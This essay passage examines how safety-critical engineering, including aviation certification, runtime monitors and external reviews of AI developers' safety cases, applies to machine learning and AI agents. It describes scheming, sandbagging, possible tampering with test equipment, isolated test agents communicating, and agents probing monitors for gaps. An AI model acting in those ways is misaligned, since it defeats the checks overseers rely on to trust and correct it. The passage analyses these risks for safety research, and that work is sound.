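The committee also treats safety in machine learning as largely a matter of performance, with thresholds and accepted errors, whereas DO-178C's objectives are about correctness. Under this approach, if a camera system misses the runway in one image out of a thousand, safety depends on whether the rest of the aircraft can tolerate the miss.

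Progress has been slow. The first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

EASA, the European regulator, calls its approach learning assurance. In its guidance, EASA lists challenges such as showing that the training and test data are correct, complete and representative, that the model is robust, and that it has no unintended behaviour. The guidance works through several applications, including a visual landing system.

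Suppose such a system must cope with ten kinds of runway, ten kinds of weather, ten lighting conditions, ten approach angles and ten states of the camera lens. That makes 100,000 combinations. Testing each with thirty images would take three million images, yet by the rule of three, thirty successes show only that the system misses fewer than 10 percent of images in that combination. A sixth factor with ten values would multiply the number of images by ten. Developers therefore have to argue that many combinations are alike. With conventional software, an engineer could support that argument by reading the code.

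EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that rules for reinforcement learning, knowledge-based methods, hybrid systems and generative AI will come later, so the proposal leaves out language models. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September, and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

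EASA's exploratory guidance goes further than its rules. EASA (2026) released a draft that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Neither the rules nor the guidance yet gives a manufacturer a way to certify a learned system whose failure could by itself bring down an airliner. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an American report published in June 2026, likewise finds that learned flight control and collision avoidance have great potential, but that it is uncertain how to certify them with confidence.

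### A simple monitor around a learned component

If designers cannot certify a learned component, they can try to make its failures harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend treating such components as untrusted black boxes and using a separate guard to check them while they run. The guard can be a small conventional program that engineers know how to verify.

Take a driverless truck in a mine. A neural network chooses the speed and direction, and a monitor watches the distance d to the nearest obstacle ahead. If the truck travels at speed v, the brakes take τ seconds to respond and then slow it by at least a, the truck needs vτ + v²/(2a) to stop. The monitor therefore applies the brakes whenever

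d < vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where m is a safety margin. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 5 metres per second squared and a margin of 3 metres, it acts at 15 metres. At twice that speed, it acts at 47 metres.

The monitor needs only a few lines of code, and a proof can cover every speed. The proof holds regardless of why the network drove towards the obstacle, or whether a new version would do so more often. The operator can therefore retrain the network every month and keep the same monitor.

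Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a complex channel with a simple backup applies here. A record of 4,600 failure-free hours can support the claim that the network heads for a collision at most once in 1,000 hours. If that claim is true, the collision rate is at most 10⁻³ per hour multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If we are 90 percent confident that the monitor is perfect, a level Bertolino and Strigini found plausible for tiny programs, the bound is 10⁻⁴ per hour. At 99.9 percent confidence, it is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

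These figures leave out the measurement of d. If thick dust hides an obstacle from both the network's cameras and the monitor's sensor once in 100,000 hours, that adds 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the better of the two bounds. A mine operator can fit radar and keep people off the road. On a public street, though, the monitor may have to recognise a child behind a parked car, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is difficult without AI. The monitor may then have to be a second learned system, different from the first, which brings back the problem of shared mistakes.

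The designer also needs a safe action for the monitor to take. Stopping is usually safe for a truck in a mine, less safe on a motorway and impossible for an airliner in flight. A monitor that can intervene can also cause accidents itself, much as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

Level C software can still be used in a critical aircraft system. Aviation's general rules for systems let designers develop one part to a lower level if an independent part, developed to the higher level, would also have to fail before a catastrophe could occur.

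### Why a general assistant is harder to bound

The monitor in the mine works because a program can detect the danger by comparing two distances. No measurement separates a helpful answer about chemistry from a dangerous one. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking a system built around a language model will usually require more AI, although conventional software can check some outputs, as a proof checker does.

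An AI checker is useful, but it is neither simple nor verified. The reasoning that leads an agent to do harm may also mislead the checker, as it probably would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

One common suggestion is to keep a system separate from its guardrails. An engineer from the telecommunications industry, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), wanted different AI systems to write the code and its guardrails, just as companies separate developers from testers. This is sensible, but models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and ask for checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating this would require testing the checkers, which raises the same problems with the oracle and the operational profile.

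Some limits on an assistant can still be simple. A program can refuse any payment above $50, block every internet connection or require a person's signature before anything goes into a company's live systems, all without judging whether the assistant's purpose is good. Another interviewee summed up this method as "box it in and prove it". The operator can also usually stop an assistant without disaster, which is an advantage over an aircraft.

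People want agents to send email, write software and buy things, and each new permission lets the agent act outside the box. A limit of $50 per payment does not prevent a damaging email. Isolation may also fail, as it did when supposedly isolated test agents found a way to communicate. Unlike a truck in a mine, a capable agent working on a difficult task may look for a gap in the monitor's rule and find one, even if nobody trained it to look.

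### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

For their most capable models, AI developers have begun to write safety cases. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances that it can act on.
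2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using methods from established safety engineering. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review. They praised the case as unusually explicit, then looked for ways it could be wrong.

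The tests were less varied than they appeared. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The table shows how strongly the reviewers thought the evidence supported each step from test results to the real world.

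| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The model might also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the safety case offered no argument against this.

Barrett and colleagues also dispute the first premise. The CrowdStrike outage happened without any stealth, through a faulty update and a failure of ordinary controls. Their other main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. That loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion or at least a hundred deaths. But CrowdStrike is well above the threshold, and one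 good counterexample is enough to refute the premise.

The reviewers' broadest objection is that DeepMind assured only the product. They identify four things that good test results leave open:

- **Version control:** whether the model in use is still the one that passed the tests.
- **The test equipment:** whether it works, and whether the model could have tampered with it.
- **Governance:** whether anyone has the authority to stop a release under commercial pressure.
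- **Culture and competence:** whether the people who run the tests are qualified and report problems openly.

The first two are necessary because they restate conditions of the failure-free bound. The value of the other two is harder to judge. Aviation has required good process for decades without anyone measuring how much it lowers the failure rate, so nobody can say how much safer good governance would make an AI company's models. Governance probably matters, if only because someone has to act when a test goes badly.

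Barrett and colleagues overstate current practice when they write that systems capable of severe harm typically require a demonstrated failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. Aviation regulators set that target but accept software without such a demonstration, and Britain's nuclear regulator allows no claim below 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based system. Barrett and colleagues are right that black-box testing cannot support 10⁻⁹ for a complex system, but the established industries have not demonstrated that figure for their own systems by other means.

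It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide anything. The reviewers judged it as a basis for deployment, though it may have been research. They say its gaps reflect the state of the field, and they do not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the adequacy of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also came to think, from examples that Anthropic withheld from the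 public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

It is legitimate to argue that a system is safe because its capabilities are limited. Aviation uses this argument when it classifies software as Level E. Cabin lighting software, for example, can be Level E because its failure cannot endanger the aircraft, however bad the program is. The argument needs little evidence about the program's reliability, but it holds only while the program cannot do much.

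Some invented numbers show how quickly the risk can rise as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, a 10 percent chance that it would try, and a 30 percent chance that the safeguards would then fail. If each figure takes account of the ones before it, the overall risk is their product, 0.03 percent. If the next model has a 90 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other figures stay the same, the risk is 2.7 percent, which is 90 times as high.

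DeepMind's safety case rests on the same kind of argument, and Barrett and colleagues point out that it will hold only for a limited time. Companies are trying to make their models more capable, and some of the abilities that would undermine the argument, such as situational awareness, also make a product more useful. The reviewers want each safety case to state how long it holds and what observation would invalidate it. Conventional safety cases also need updating when the system changes, but aircraft manufacturers do not usually pursue changes that would remove the main reason for believing the aircraft is safe.

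### How far the lessons transfer

Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to adopt the discipline of critical systems nearly whole. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply the practice behind aircraft flight control to AI companies' safety frameworks. Their position is that engineers should assess the whole system in its setting and build several layers of defence, so that no single failure causes an accident. In the workshop paper they go further, calling the alignment of opaque models intractable and urging developers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. (Bloomfield was also one of DeepMind's reviewers, so the review is not independent support for this view.)

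Their case for outside limits is persuasive, but it doesn't seem necessary to choose between the two aims. The rate of harm depends on both how often a model attempts something harmful and how often the guard fails to stop it. If even part of the 200-fold drop in attempted attacks between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 reflects better alignment, work on the model achieved a reduction that few guards could match, though the guard would still be worth having.

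Bloomfield and Rushby also judged in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was a long way off. That judgment is harder to defend after the progress of 2026, but their argument for outside limits doesn't depend on it. More capable models make those limits more necessary and harder to enforce.

Others think AI is too unlike engineered software for the old methods to work. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Defense Department, that procedures designed for deterministic systems may be insufficient. Models are opaque, a tiny change in the input can produce a chaotic change in the output, usually no theory guarantees their behaviour, and they may change after deployment. Shaw adds that because generative AI is built on statistics, any assurance about it can only be a statement of probability.

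Not all of these differences are new, since ordinary software can also respond wildly to a small change in its inputs, and claims about its reliability are also probabilistic. Opacity matters more, because it rules out the objectives that involve comparing a requirement with the code. Hazard analysis, version control, independent review and a safe fallback are still possible. Kapusta and colleagues still keep the structured safety argument and many existing standards, and remark that AI projects often ignore the literature on them.

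Another option is to accept that AI is different and keep it out of critical jobs. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes this position in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It considers black-box systems, whose decisions nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for the aviation uses it discusses, and says the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of control. Excluding such a system protects passengers from unproven technology, but any accidents it would have prevented will still happen.

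A third view is that most of this worry is misplaced. An AI system that reads insurance claims, for example, only has to do the job better than a clerk. If clerks get one claim in a hundred wrong, 300 claims without an error are enough to show at 95 percent confidence that the system does better. Shaw comes close to this position with her idea of sufficient correctness, which is that software has to be good enough for its purpose, and that perfection is seldom worth its cost when people can catch or tolerate the failures. Self-driving cars are the best example, since Waymo could show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers without approaching aviation's reliability figures.

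For most uses this seems right, but an average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen together. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a new rule, about ten will misread it, and almost never more than thirty. If 1,000 copies of one model replace them, and the model has a 1 percent chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of errors is still ten, but in practice either none of the copies will misread it or all of them will. A company that can absorb thirty wrong decisions may not survive a thousand.

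Some harms also have no useful human baseline. Nobody knows how often a trusted employee with access to a large company's systems would cause a disaster, and an employee does not work in a million places at once. Shaw argues that the confidence a system needs depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely a person is to notice trouble in time. Successful software tends to take on new duties, and she warns that the required confidence should rise when it does. An assistant that drafts replies for a clerk to check can fairly be held to the clerk's standard, but that standard no longer covers the worst case once the assistant sends replies to every customer without review.
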